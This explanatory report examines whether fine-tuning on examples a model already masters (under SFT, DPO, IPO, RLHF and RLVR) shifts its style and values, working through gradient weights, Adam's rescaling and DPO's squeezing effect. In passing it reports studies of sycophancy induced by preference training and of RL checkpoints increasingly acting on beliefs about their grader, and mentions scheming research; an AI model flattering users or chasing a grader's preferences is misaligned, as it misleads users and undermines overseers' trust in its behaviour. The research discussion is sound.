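# Easy examples in fine-tuning and their side effects on a model's style and values

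## What is an easy example, and why might training on it do harm?

Fine-tuning turns a general language model into a usable assistant. The model has already learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of examples that show, rank or score the kind of response its developers want. Many of these examples soon become easy, meaning that the model already answers correctly or already favours the better of two responses, but training continues on them anyway.

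The usual objection to training on easy examples is that it wastes computing time, but a less familiar one is that it may harm the model. A model with nothing left to learn from an example's substance may keep learning its surface features, and become more long-winded, uniform, mannered or inclined to agree with users. Whether this can happen at all depends on the training method.

### One prompt, four methods

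An everyday request might be "A recipe for four people uses 300 grams of rice. How much do I need for six?" The answer is 450 grams. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over all the responses it might give to such a prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a finished response. For example, if someone has written "You'll need 450 grams, which is 75 grams per person," training pushes the policy, token by token, toward producing exactly that string. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each target token, averaged over the response. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the original next-token training uses the same loss. SFT differs mainly in its data and in masking the prompt, so that the policy learns to write responses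 and not to imitate users' questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses. For the rice question, they might see a bare "450 grams" and a version that shows the working, and mark one as better. Thousands of these preference pairs train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single score. Only differences between scores matter. A wider gap means a higher predicted probability that a person would pick the higher-scoring response. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty usually discourages the policy from drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

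Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but skips the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The key quantity is the margin, which is how much further training has shifted the policy toward the chosen version of the rice answer than toward the rejected one. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward, but that it is implicit in the policy's own probabilities.

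In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades each response, so no one has to judge it. The program extracts the final number and returns 1 if it is the correct answer, 450, and 0 otherwise. A short reply and a page of working therefore get the same reward if their final answers match. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of responses, called rollouts, and trains the policy to favor those that score above the group's average.

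### When an example counts as easy

In SFT, an example is easy when its loss is low, which means the policy would already have written something very close to the target. A DPO pair is easy when its margin is large, and an RLVR problem is easy when the policy's success rate on it is near 1. *Saturation* means that the relevant measure has almost no room left to improve.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a success rate "near 1" at 15/16. Training sampled 16 rollouts per problem, so above that rate a group contains less than one failure on average. By this measure, a small reasoning model had saturated 4,602 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard mathematics collection, before the paper's own training began. It solved 2,455 of them on all 128 attempts.

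Easy examples are harder to define in RLHF because a standard reward model's scores have no upper limit, so no score marks the rice question as finished. One can call a prompt easy when the policy's answers would already satisfy a sensible reader, but the training signal does not include that judgement. Training still reinforces any feature that raises a score from 2.1 to 2.4, until the KL penalty or the end of the run stops the increase.

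How easy an example is depends on both the example and the current policy, so it changes during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 grade-school word problems through a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sampling 32 answers to each problem at every checkpoint. The mean success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. At the start, the model solved 270 of the problems between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of the time. By the end, only 56 of those were still in that range.

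Li and colleagues also report that easiness fluctuates, with 53 percent of problems reversing direction at least once when they counted only moves of 12.5 percentage points or more. That figure may be inflated by noise, because each estimate used only 32 answers. For a problem the model solves half the time, chance alone gives the difference between two estimates a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. At a threshold of 25 points, the share of problems that reversed fell to 5 percent. The growth of the easy pool and the ordering of problems by difficulty look more reliable. Success rates at the start and at the end had a rank correlation of 0.81, so the problems that began as the easiest mostly stayed among the easiest.

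Difficulty also depends on the model in SFT. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), stronger base models benefited from a broader range of difficulty than weaker ones, and easy data stopped helping sooner than hard data. The same dataset therefore becomes easier when a developer reuses it on a better model.

Easy examples can still be useful. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that adjusts each example's weight during training. The method gave easy examples a high weight at first, then cut it rapidly. Any harm would start after the model has learned what it can from an easy example.

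### Right answer, different wording

The definitions above do not separate a response's content from its style, but the main worry is about examples whose content is easy for the policy and whose style is not. Suppose the policy reliably answers "450 grams," while the SFT target reads "Great question! You'll need 450 grams." The policy might give the number a probability of 0.99 given the preceding words, but give "Great" a probability of only 0.02 as the opening word. The loss is then about 0.01 on the number and about 3.9 on "Great," so training on this example would mostly teach the policy how to open a response.

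The model has already mastered the content of such an example but not its style. The example's average loss may not be low, so a search for easy examples based on average loss could miss it. Preference methods can also train a model's style on questions it already answers correctly. In RLHF, every sampled answer may be correct, in which case the reward model's scores differ only because of style. A DPO pair may consist of two correct answers, one of which uses bulleted steps.

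In principle, style cannot affect the reward in RLVR, because the checker uses only the final number. In practice, recipes often add other terms to the reward. Lambert lists format rewards and length penalties among the common practices for reasoning models, and Li and colleagues used a small length reward that favoured answers of 60 to 650 tokens. When the policy always solves a problem, only these added terms can give its rollouts different rewards.

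Fine-tuning can change a model's style a great deal. Lambert prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, one from Tülu 3 70B before DPO and one from after. The earlier version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The later one gave similar information at greater length, with numbered lists and bold headings, even though its developers had used a length-controlled form of DPO. This is a single example, but broader comparisons also found changes in style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) generated text with fine-tuned models and checked how the base model would have ranked each token. Their choices matched at most positions and differed mainly on discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the comparison on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. A substantial part of the shift from SFT seemed to concern what to say and how to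 present it, while GRPO changed the original distribution much less.

Fine-tuning is not entirely superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part and found that it consists mostly of stylistic patterns for structuring a response, but does not account for everything. Lambert goes further and calls the superficial view wrong, arguing that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model long chains of reasoning that raise its scores on other reasoning tests.

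These comparisons covered whole training runs and did not sort the examples by difficulty. They support the premise that style is a large part of what fine-tuning changes, which the worry about easy examples depends on. They don't show whether easy examples change style more than hard ones do. Easy examples may not, because if the person who wrote the rice answer opens every response with "Great question!", the hard examples contain the greeting too.

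### Four claims that can fail separately

Training on examples the model has already mastered can do harm only if they still change the model. Whether they do depends on the training method. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that all score 1 provides no reward differences to learn from. In DPO, a pair counts for less as its margin grows. In RLHF, the reward for a prompt has no maximum, so there is always room to increase it. A direct test is to compare the policy before and after further training on examples it had already mastered.

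The change must also favour style over substance, which longer answers after training do not establish by themselves. A more informative test trains one copy of a model on easy examples and another on hard ones, with the same writing style and the same number of updates. Both kinds of example may well change the model's style equally, while the easy ones teach it nothing else. Style would then make up a larger share of what the easy examples teach, but the total effect on style would be the same, so replacing them with hard examples would not make the model less mannered.

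Habits learned from easy examples may also carry over to other prompts. Greeting people who ask about rice is harmless, but if that habit grows into flattery, it can do more harm when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) show in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that this general sort of spillover happens. They used DPO to train open-weight models on pairs that favoured a single trait, such as curiosity or honesty. The training also altered other traits and made the models more validating and sycophantic. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.) However, they selected their data by trait, not by difficulty.

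The practical claim is that removing mastered examples prevents the harm. This could be false even if the earlier claims are true, because the remaining examples may teach the same habits. Removal could also work only because a smaller dataset often means fewer updates of every kind. Developers already filter out easy problems in RLVR, and Lambert reports that many recipes keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. They do this because problems the model always or never solves produce no gradient, so the popularity of the practice is not evidence about side effects.

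### What "values" means

In this report, a model's values are dispositions that researchers measure on prompts outside the training data, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, which side it takes on a contested question, and whether its manner is warm or brisk. Saying that training changed these values doesn't imply anything about what the model cares about.

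Researchers define a model's values differently. Arora and colleagues mean behavioural traits that a model can express in generated text. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe values as latent positions but measure stances. They put 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration to a model at successive points in training, sampled five responses to each, and had GPT-4o classify every response as supporting, neutral or opposed. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote more than 2,000 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two courses of action, then recorded which one each of 25 models recommended.

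All three look at what models do with a prompt rather than how they describe themselves, which is sensible because models' self-descriptions don't always match their behaviour. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models frequently endorsed statements such as "think before acting" and then often recommended the impulsive option. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' self-descriptions predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own did.

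One weakness of measuring conduct is that the results depend on the setting. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values a model expresses shift substantially with minor changes of context. A comparison of a model before and after training therefore needs to use the same prompts both times, preferably with several wordings of each. Otherwise, the effect of a change in phrasing can be mistaken for a change in the model's disposition.

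Even a careful comparison does not reveal a model's internal goals, if it has any. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that researchers can guess an animal's drives fairly safely, but that it is still disputed which drives to attribute to a language model. Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that different internal organisations can produce the same output. Good behaviour is ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an increasingly capable system with bad objectives may be helpful because helpfulness serves those objectives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) therefore asks researchers who study scheming in AI to use proper control conditions and less mentalistic language.

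If a model agrees with its users more often after fine-tuning, it may have picked up a verbal habit, or it may be producing whatever it believes its grader rewards. The rate of agreement is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes an intervention. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model on synthetic documents that described a grader's preferences in opposite ways, then checked how far each copy's behaviour followed. On several tasks, successive checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, sided with the grader more and more. A transcript of the model's answers would not have been enough to show this, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them.

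## How much does a mastered example still change the model?

Training uses gradients to adjust a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. An example's gradient measures how quickly, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly. In SFT and DPO, a mastered example's gradient is small but not zero, so its influence depends on how many other small gradients point the same way and on how the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, uses them.

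### The pull of a single token

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to these logits as each token's predicted probability minus a target, which is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all others. When the policy gives the training token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.01. In the rice example, the policy gave "Great" a probability of only 0.02 as the opening word, so the magnitude is 0.98, which is 98 times as large.

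Training adjusts the model's parameters, though, not its logits. *ProFit* (2026) proves a lower bound on the size of the parameter gradient that rises as a token's probability falls. The proof assumes that the parameters can move the logits in every direction. This is plausible when the output layer is trained, but not when a developer freezes it and trains small adapters elsewhere, because the logits of a very large vocabulary can then vary in only a few thousand dimensions. An upper bound doesn't need this assumption. By the chain rule, the size of the parameter gradient is at most that of the logit gradient times a factor that measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. Near-certain tokens therefore have small parameter gradients unless that factor is unusually large.

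An experiment in *SRFT* (2025) is consistent with this. A reinforcement learning run performed about the same with the gradients cut off for tokens the model was nearly certain about. The experiment measured only task performance, so it could have missed a small effect on style.

Easy tokens are also far more numerous than hard ones, and researchers disagree about which matter more in total. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) concludes from the logit formula that uncertain tokens dominate the SFT gradient. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues instead that training is used up on common, easy tokens before the model learns the rare ones that matter. Its inequality compares the average gradient of an easy token with that of a hard one, which contradicts the formula. The claim is more defensible if it is about totals, since a thousand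 tokens with probability 0.99 do outweigh a few with probability 0.02 if their gradients all point in the same direction.

Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, describe a set of housing law questions in which citation strings made up 81 percent of the weight in the loss and answers only 5 percent. When they gave answers, citations and prose equal shares, a 9-billion-parameter model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with its score rising from 0.65 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. It still recalled the citations. Changing the shares also changed how much fine-tuning weakened the model's safety guardrails, while task accuracy stayed the same.

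So abundant tokens can crowd out scarce ones, and the balance between them affects behaviour that nobody was trying to train. But the model had not already mastered the citations, since it picked the right one out of ten only 58 percent of the time before training. The 81 percent is also a share of tokens, not of gradient, and the citations' share of the gradient would shrink as the model learned them.

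### What remains once the content is known

If the content of an answer is easy, most of the remaining loss must come from something else, and some early evidence suggests it may be style. In 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* found few differences between base models and their tuned versions, and those differences were mainly stylistic. Across 1,000 responses from Llama-2-7b-chat, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. Across three pairs of models, two trained with SFT and one with RLHF, only 5 to 7 percent of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. The differences were largest at the start of a response. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could supply the facts.

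Those figures show where fine-tuning changed the finished model, not which tokens had the highest loss during training. They also come from chat models, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may not be superficial in the same way.

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss itself. The study fine-tuned four models on correct solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems, with one set of solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and another from gpt-oss-120b. Before Qwen3-8B was trained on the DeepSeek data, about 55 percent of tokens already had a loss below 0.1, and about 75 percent did afterwards. Much of this low-loss text was routine calculation. The tokens with the highest loss were mainly words that mark a turn in the reasoning. In the DeepSeek data these included "Perhaps", "Another"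 and "Now", whose average loss fell from 3.54 to 1.53.

The logit formula converts these losses into pulls. A token with a loss below 0.1 has a probability above 0.90 and a pull below 0.10, while a token with a loss of 1.53 has a probability of about 0.22 and a pull of about 0.78. Ten tokens with a loss of 1.53 therefore have a larger total pull than 75 easy ones, even if every easy token has a loss just under 0.1.

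These turning words can affect the reasoning, since "Perhaps" can start a new approach to the problem. The fine-tuned models picked up DeepSeek's habit of jumping between ideas. After training on DeepSeek's solutions, Qwen3-8B was more likely to follow one new idea with another without working either out. To test whether the habit mattered, Li, Xi and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the half of the DeepSeek solutions with the fewest branching words, and another on the half with the most. The first averaged 59.6 percent on five benchmarks and the second 56.2 percent. All the training solutions reached the right answer, so the way they were written had affected how well the model performed.

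However, the loss can stay high even when training no longer changes the policy on average. Suppose 30 percent of the target answers to similar questions open with "Great", and the policy has learned to give the word a probability of 0.3. Each answer that opens with "Great" pushes the word's logit up by 0.7, and each one that doesn't pushes it down by 0.3. These changes cancel across the dataset because 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3. The loss stays high because the policy can't predict which answers will open with "Great".

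*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* describes the SFT update as collapsing the distribution at every position, which is true of a single target in isolation but not of a dataset in which similar contexts continue in different ways. Repeated passes over the data make this distinction weaker, because a large model can memorise how each answer opens. Still, SFT mostly moves a habit toward its frequency in the data. Easy examples can teach the model their writer's mannerisms, but the loss does not push the model to use them more often than the writer did. Decoding can still exaggerate a habit. If it always picks the most likely token, an opening with a probability of 0.6 appears every time.

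### Ninety-five easy pairs against five hard ones

DPO has no equivalent stopping point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that each preference pair's gradient is weighted by β × σ(−margin), where β sets how strongly training ties the policy to the reference model and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because β is the same for every pair, it can be left out when comparing them. The remaining weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4, and it approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use this decline to argue that pairs with small margins carry the strongest learning signal.

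A pair can become easy, with a margin of 4, without a large change at any single token. If β is 0.1, that margin means training has shifted the log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 40, which is 0.2 per token when spread over 200 tokens.

The declining weight seems to be important. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without it could cause the language model to degenerate. Training at full strength on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly could explain this, but the experiment removed the weighting from all pairs at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the easy ones.

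Many small weights can still add up. Consider a batch of 100 pairs in which 95 are easy, with a margin of 4, and five are hard, with a margin of 0. The easy pairs have a total weight of 95 × 0.018, or about 1.71, and the hard pairs have 5 × 0.5, or 2.5. The easy pairs thus supply about 41 percent of the weight. That share is very sensitive to the margin:

| Margin of the 95 easy pairs | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of the batch |
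|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 11.3 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.7 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.23 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 1% |

The effect of the easy pairs also depends on the directions of their gradients. Suppose the pairs differ only in weight and direction. If every pair's gradient pointed in an unrelated direction, the 95 easy gradients would have a combined length of 0.018 × √95, or about 0.18, against 1.12 for the five hard pairs, and the easy pairs would hardly matter. But if all 95 chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, and their gradients only favour length, they add up to the full 0.018 × 95, or 1.71, in that direction. Real batches fall somewhere in between.

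Whether the easy pairs determine the change in length depends on the hard pairs. If the chosen answer is also longer in all five hard pairs, those five contribute more to the push than the 95 easy pairs do. If it is shorter in all five, the net push is toward shorter answers. If it is longer in three and shorter in two, the hard pairs contribute a net push of only 0.5, and the easy pairs have the larger effect. So the worry applies most to a surface feature that nearly all easy pairs share and on which the hard pairs roughly cancel out.

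The push on any one pair also fades quickly. If each step raises a pair's margin in proportion to its weight, getting from 0 to 8 takes about 52 times as many steps as getting from 0 to 4. (Part of the growth may come from making the rejected response less likely, not the chosen one more so, which has side effects of its own.)

### A loss with a target margin

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the endless push in DPO to the way it models preferences. If people always prefer one answer to another, the preference model can match their choices only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This often happens with real datasets. If 80 percent of people would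 choose one answer but only one person labels the pair, the data record a preference of 100 percent.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target. In DPO's units, with the two methods' penalty constants set equal, the target is a margin of 0.5 for every pair. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the coefficient on each pair's gradient, which is proportional to the distance from the target and changes sign beyond it. A pair at margin 0 gets a push up, a pair at 0.5 gets none, and a pair at 4 gets a push down seven times as strong as the first. Under IPO, a mastered pair that has passed the target therefore still changes the model, but in the direction that shrinks its margin. The drawback is that every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a pair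 with an obvious winner gets no larger a target than one that is close to a coin toss, and that hard pairs get a stronger signal than their small true difference calls for.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the DPO and IPO losses on a toy problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair. DPO put all its probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. Each run had 18,000 steps with nine samples per step, so each comparison came up about 54,000 times. Fine-tuning a language model usually involves only a few passes over the data, so the experiment shows where DPO leads if training continues long enough, but not how far a normal run gets.

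### Continuing after every example is right

The strongest theoretical case against the worry comes from a result about training that continues indefinitely. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data for which some setting of the parameters gets every example right. The result covers losses such as the logistic loss, which DPO applies to its margin, and the paper extends it to the cross-entropy loss used in SFT.

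They proved that the overall size of the parameters keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction approaches a fixed limit. Only the examples with the smallest margins determine that limit, and so the classifier's eventual decisions, because an example's weight in each update falls exponentially with its margin. An example with a margin of 1 has about 20 times the weight of one with a margin of 4. When the parameters have doubled in size, the margins are 2 and 8 and the ratio is about 400, because the easier example loses weight faster.

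This makes a peculiarity found only in easy examples unlikely to dominate, but it offers less protection against a feature that all the examples share. In the limit, training reaches the solution that separates the data with the smallest parameters. That solution relies heavily on common features, because one large parameter can replace many small ones. If the chosen answer is longer in every pair, including the hard ones, training will still favour length.

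As the parameters grow, the model also becomes more confident. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, when it already got at least 99.9 percent of its training images right, its error rate on new images fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 percent. Its loss on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because it became more confident in the mistakes it still made.

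The theorem applies only partly to fine-tuning a language model, and one reason is that fine-tuning is too short. The distance from the limiting direction shrinks as 1/log(steps), so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, explain that the proof relies on later updates eventually outweighing the early ones. That doesn't happen in a few epochs starting from a pretrained model, so the starting point still matters, as does everything that easy examples contributed before they became easy.

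The setting also differs from fine-tuning. Soudry and colleagues cover deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the pattern of active units stays fixed. Lippl and colleagues extend the result to some nonlinear networks, but the shared parameters change which solution counts as the smallest. SFT data are often not separable, since the same opening can continue in several acceptable ways. DPO pairs are closer to separable, because each usually has one label and a large model can fit them all.

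### How Adam rescales small gradients

The theorem also assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient, which is not how developers usually train language models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) found that every disclosed pre-training optimizer among 28 leading models was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Adam and AdamW are also common in fine-tuning. When Soudry and colleagues ran Adam on a small dataset for two million epochs, the model classified every training example correctly but did not reach the solution that their theorem gives for ordinary gradient descent. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the hardest examples eventually take over when language models are trained in the usual way.

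For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) gives the step as η × *m* / (√*v* + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, *m* and √*v* shrink by the same factor, so the step stays almost the same size. Both averages are corrected for the start of the run, so at the first step they equal the gradient and its square, and the step is about η whether the gradient is 0.5 or 0.0005. If a developer starts a run on data the model has already mastered, small gradients alone will not keep the updates small.

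Adam takes longer to adjust when examples become easy during a run. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and then drops to 0.01. The step soon falls to about a hundredth of its former size, because *v* still reflects the earlier, larger gradients. If *v* keeps 99.9 percent of its value at each step, Adam's usual default, the step needs about 10,000 updates to recover to 83 percent of its old size, more than many fine-tuning runs contain. If *v* keeps 95 percent, another common setting, 200 updates are enough.

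The step returns to nearly full size only if the small gradients keep the same sign, so that *m* stays close to √*v* in magnitude. If the sign flips at random, the gradients mostly cancel in *m* but not in *v*, and the parameter barely drifts. A slight preference for longer answers throughout the easy data could therefore produce substantial updates, while the remaining peculiarities of individual examples would not.

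Adam uses the combined gradient of the mixed batch of 95 easy pairs and five hard ones, so it does not change the two groups' relative influence on a parameter that both affect. But it scales each parameter's step separately, so a parameter that only the easy pairs affect can take as large a step as one that only the hard pairs affect. Because features in a language model are usually spread over many shared parameters, the real effect should be weaker than it would be if each group affected separate parameters.

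Ordinary gradient descent would keep the steps from easy data small, but *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) found that it performed poorly in pretraining a 130-million-parameter language model. A more practical way to limit the steps is to lower the learning rate toward zero during training, as many recipes do. The steps are then smallest near the end, when the most examples have become easy.

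## What does preference training do to pairs already ranked correctly?

DPO can widen the gap between two responses by making the rejected one less likely. If that response is already very unlikely, lowering its probability further frees almost no probability for other responses. But the update still changes how likely those other responses are, including ones nobody has labelled.

### Where the probability goes

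Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. The update is the SFT update with its sign reversed, so a step of size 1 raises each of the first three tokens' logits by that token's probability and lowers the fourth token's logit by 0.99.

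Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit's change, then divided by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The sum here is 1.76, so a token gains probability only if its logit rose by more than the natural logarithm of 1.76, which is about 0.56. Only the first token's logit rose that much, and the probabilities become about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002.

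The two middle tokens have lost probability although nobody rejected them. They also supplied most of the top token's gain, which was about 0.103, because the rejected token had only 0.01 to give. The result is quite different when the rejected token is a likely one:

| Probability before | After rejecting the 0.01 token | After rejecting the 0.20 token | After rejecting the 0.70 token |
|---|---|---|---|
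| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

When the rejected token starts at a probability of 0.20, the probability it loses accounts for about four fifths of the top token's gain. When the rejected token is itself the most likely token, the other three all gain probability.

Ren and Sutherland prove part of this for a simplified model in which only the output layer learns. The rejected token's probability always falls, and that of the most likely other token always rises. Whether the remaining tokens rise or fall depends on the distribution, but they are more likely to fall if it is sharply peaked or if the rejected token was already improbable. In a toy test with 50 classes, they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The top class rose and all the others fell, including three that had been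 fairly likely. When they pushed down the top class instead, those three rose.

This is one reason DPO often works better on responses sampled from the current policy, which are usually likely under that policy. Many preference datasets contain responses written by people or other models, and the policy may assign a low probability to both responses in a pair. Training then shifts probability towards outputs that were already likely, which may not resemble the chosen response. This can strengthen habits from earlier training even if no preference label supports them.

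### Unlikely responses and large margins

DPO doesn't necessarily treat a pair as easy just because its rejected response is very unlikely. The policy and the reference model are identical at the first step, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however unlikely its rejected response is. At a margin of 4, the pair's weight is much smaller, and a step scaled down to match would raise the top token's probability in the example only from 0.70 to about 0.702.

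So for pairs that the model ranked correctly before DPO began, each update should squeeze hardest early in DPO. A filter for large margins would miss these pairs at the start and catch them only after most of the squeezing was over.

Two of Ren and Sutherland's experiments fit this account. In one, they gave models zero, one or ten epochs of SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. After longer SFT, the probabilities of the responses they tracked fell faster once DPO started. Long SFT makes the distribution more peaked and can make rejected responses less likely, both of which should strengthen the squeeze.

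In the other, they included the rejected responses in the SFT data, so that DPO would no longer push down improbable responses. They used a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 5,000 preference pairs. Before DPO, the altered model was slightly worse than an ordinary one, winning 47 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 percent, or 60 percent with Claude as the judge. The tracked responses also lost probability more slowly. However, the change doubled the number of SFT examples and affected every pair, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

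### Why the chosen response can become less likely

DPO applies the same weight to the log probabilities of both responses, with opposite signs, but the resulting gradients on the logits are unequal. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient on its own logit has a magnitude of the pair's weight times 1 − *p*. If a typical token has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.2 in the rejected one, the upward gradient is 0.1 times the weight and the downward gradient is 0.8 times the weight, which is eight times as large. This ratio keeps growing as the probabilities of the chosen tokens approach one and those of the rejected tokens approach zero. The shrinking weight reduces both gradients by the same factor, so it doesn't correct the imbalance.

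This applies only after the two responses diverge. At the first token where they differ, both have the same context, so the terms for all other tokens cancel, leaving an equal push up on the chosen token and down on the rejected one. After that, the tokens follow different text, and their updates no longer cancel exactly. But the updates still change the same parameters, so a strong push against the rejected response can also lower the probability of similar responses, including the chosen one.

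The DPO loss does not prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log probabilities. If the chosen response's log probability falls by 20 and the rejected one's by 60, the difference grows by 40. With β at 0.1, the margin rises by 4 and the loss falls, even though the chosen response is about 485 million times less likely than before.

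Ren and Sutherland observed the same pattern in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the two original responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. The chosen response often gained probability at first and then lost it, but the rejected one fell faster, so the margin kept growing. The other tracked responses also became less likely.

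The missing probability had gone to the model's top-ranked tokens. At each position in the chosen response, the researchers recorded the log probability of whichever token the model ranked first. The sum of these log probabilities over a response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs of DPO. Such a sharp distribution makes repeated phrases more likely, and some of the trained models produced degenerate text.

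These runs used randomly selected pairs, so they show that the chosen response can lose probability in ordinary DPO, but they don't show that easy pairs cause the loss. Ren (2025) also acknowledges in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that the experiments went no further than medium-sized datasets and models of about 3 billion parameters.

### Easy negatives in image captioning

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, attribute the squeezing effect specifically to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose probability is already close to zero. They studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They argue that an easy negative adds little to the loss but can still produce a large, badly aimed gradient, because DPO's weight falls too slowly. They are most concerned about pairs that keep 1 to 20 percent of the maximum weight, which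 corresponds to margins between about 4.6 and 1.4.

However, a pair's weight shrinks along with its loss. The gradient that the weight multiplies stays large, because a rejected response can contain hundreds of unlikely tokens. Measurement is needed to tell whether the product is large compared with the gradients of hard pairs, and the paper's formal analysis does not provide it.

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues selected 10,000 simple examples from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They trained one model on them with DPO and another with a modified loss, then compared each model's predictions on 1,000 other examples before and after training. DPO shifted the predicted distribution by a total variation distance of 0.45, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), while the modified loss shifted it by 0.15. In sample predictions, the DPO model often gave the top token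 more than 80 percent of the probability, compared with 50 to 60 percent for the other model. The DPO model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25, while the other model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

The test shows that the new loss changes the model less, but it can't show whether simple examples squeeze the distribution more than hard ones, because both models trained on simple examples. The two models may also have had different starting points. The main text describes a shared starting model trained with a special form of SFT, but an appendix gives the same DPO distances for a model trained with ordinary SFT.

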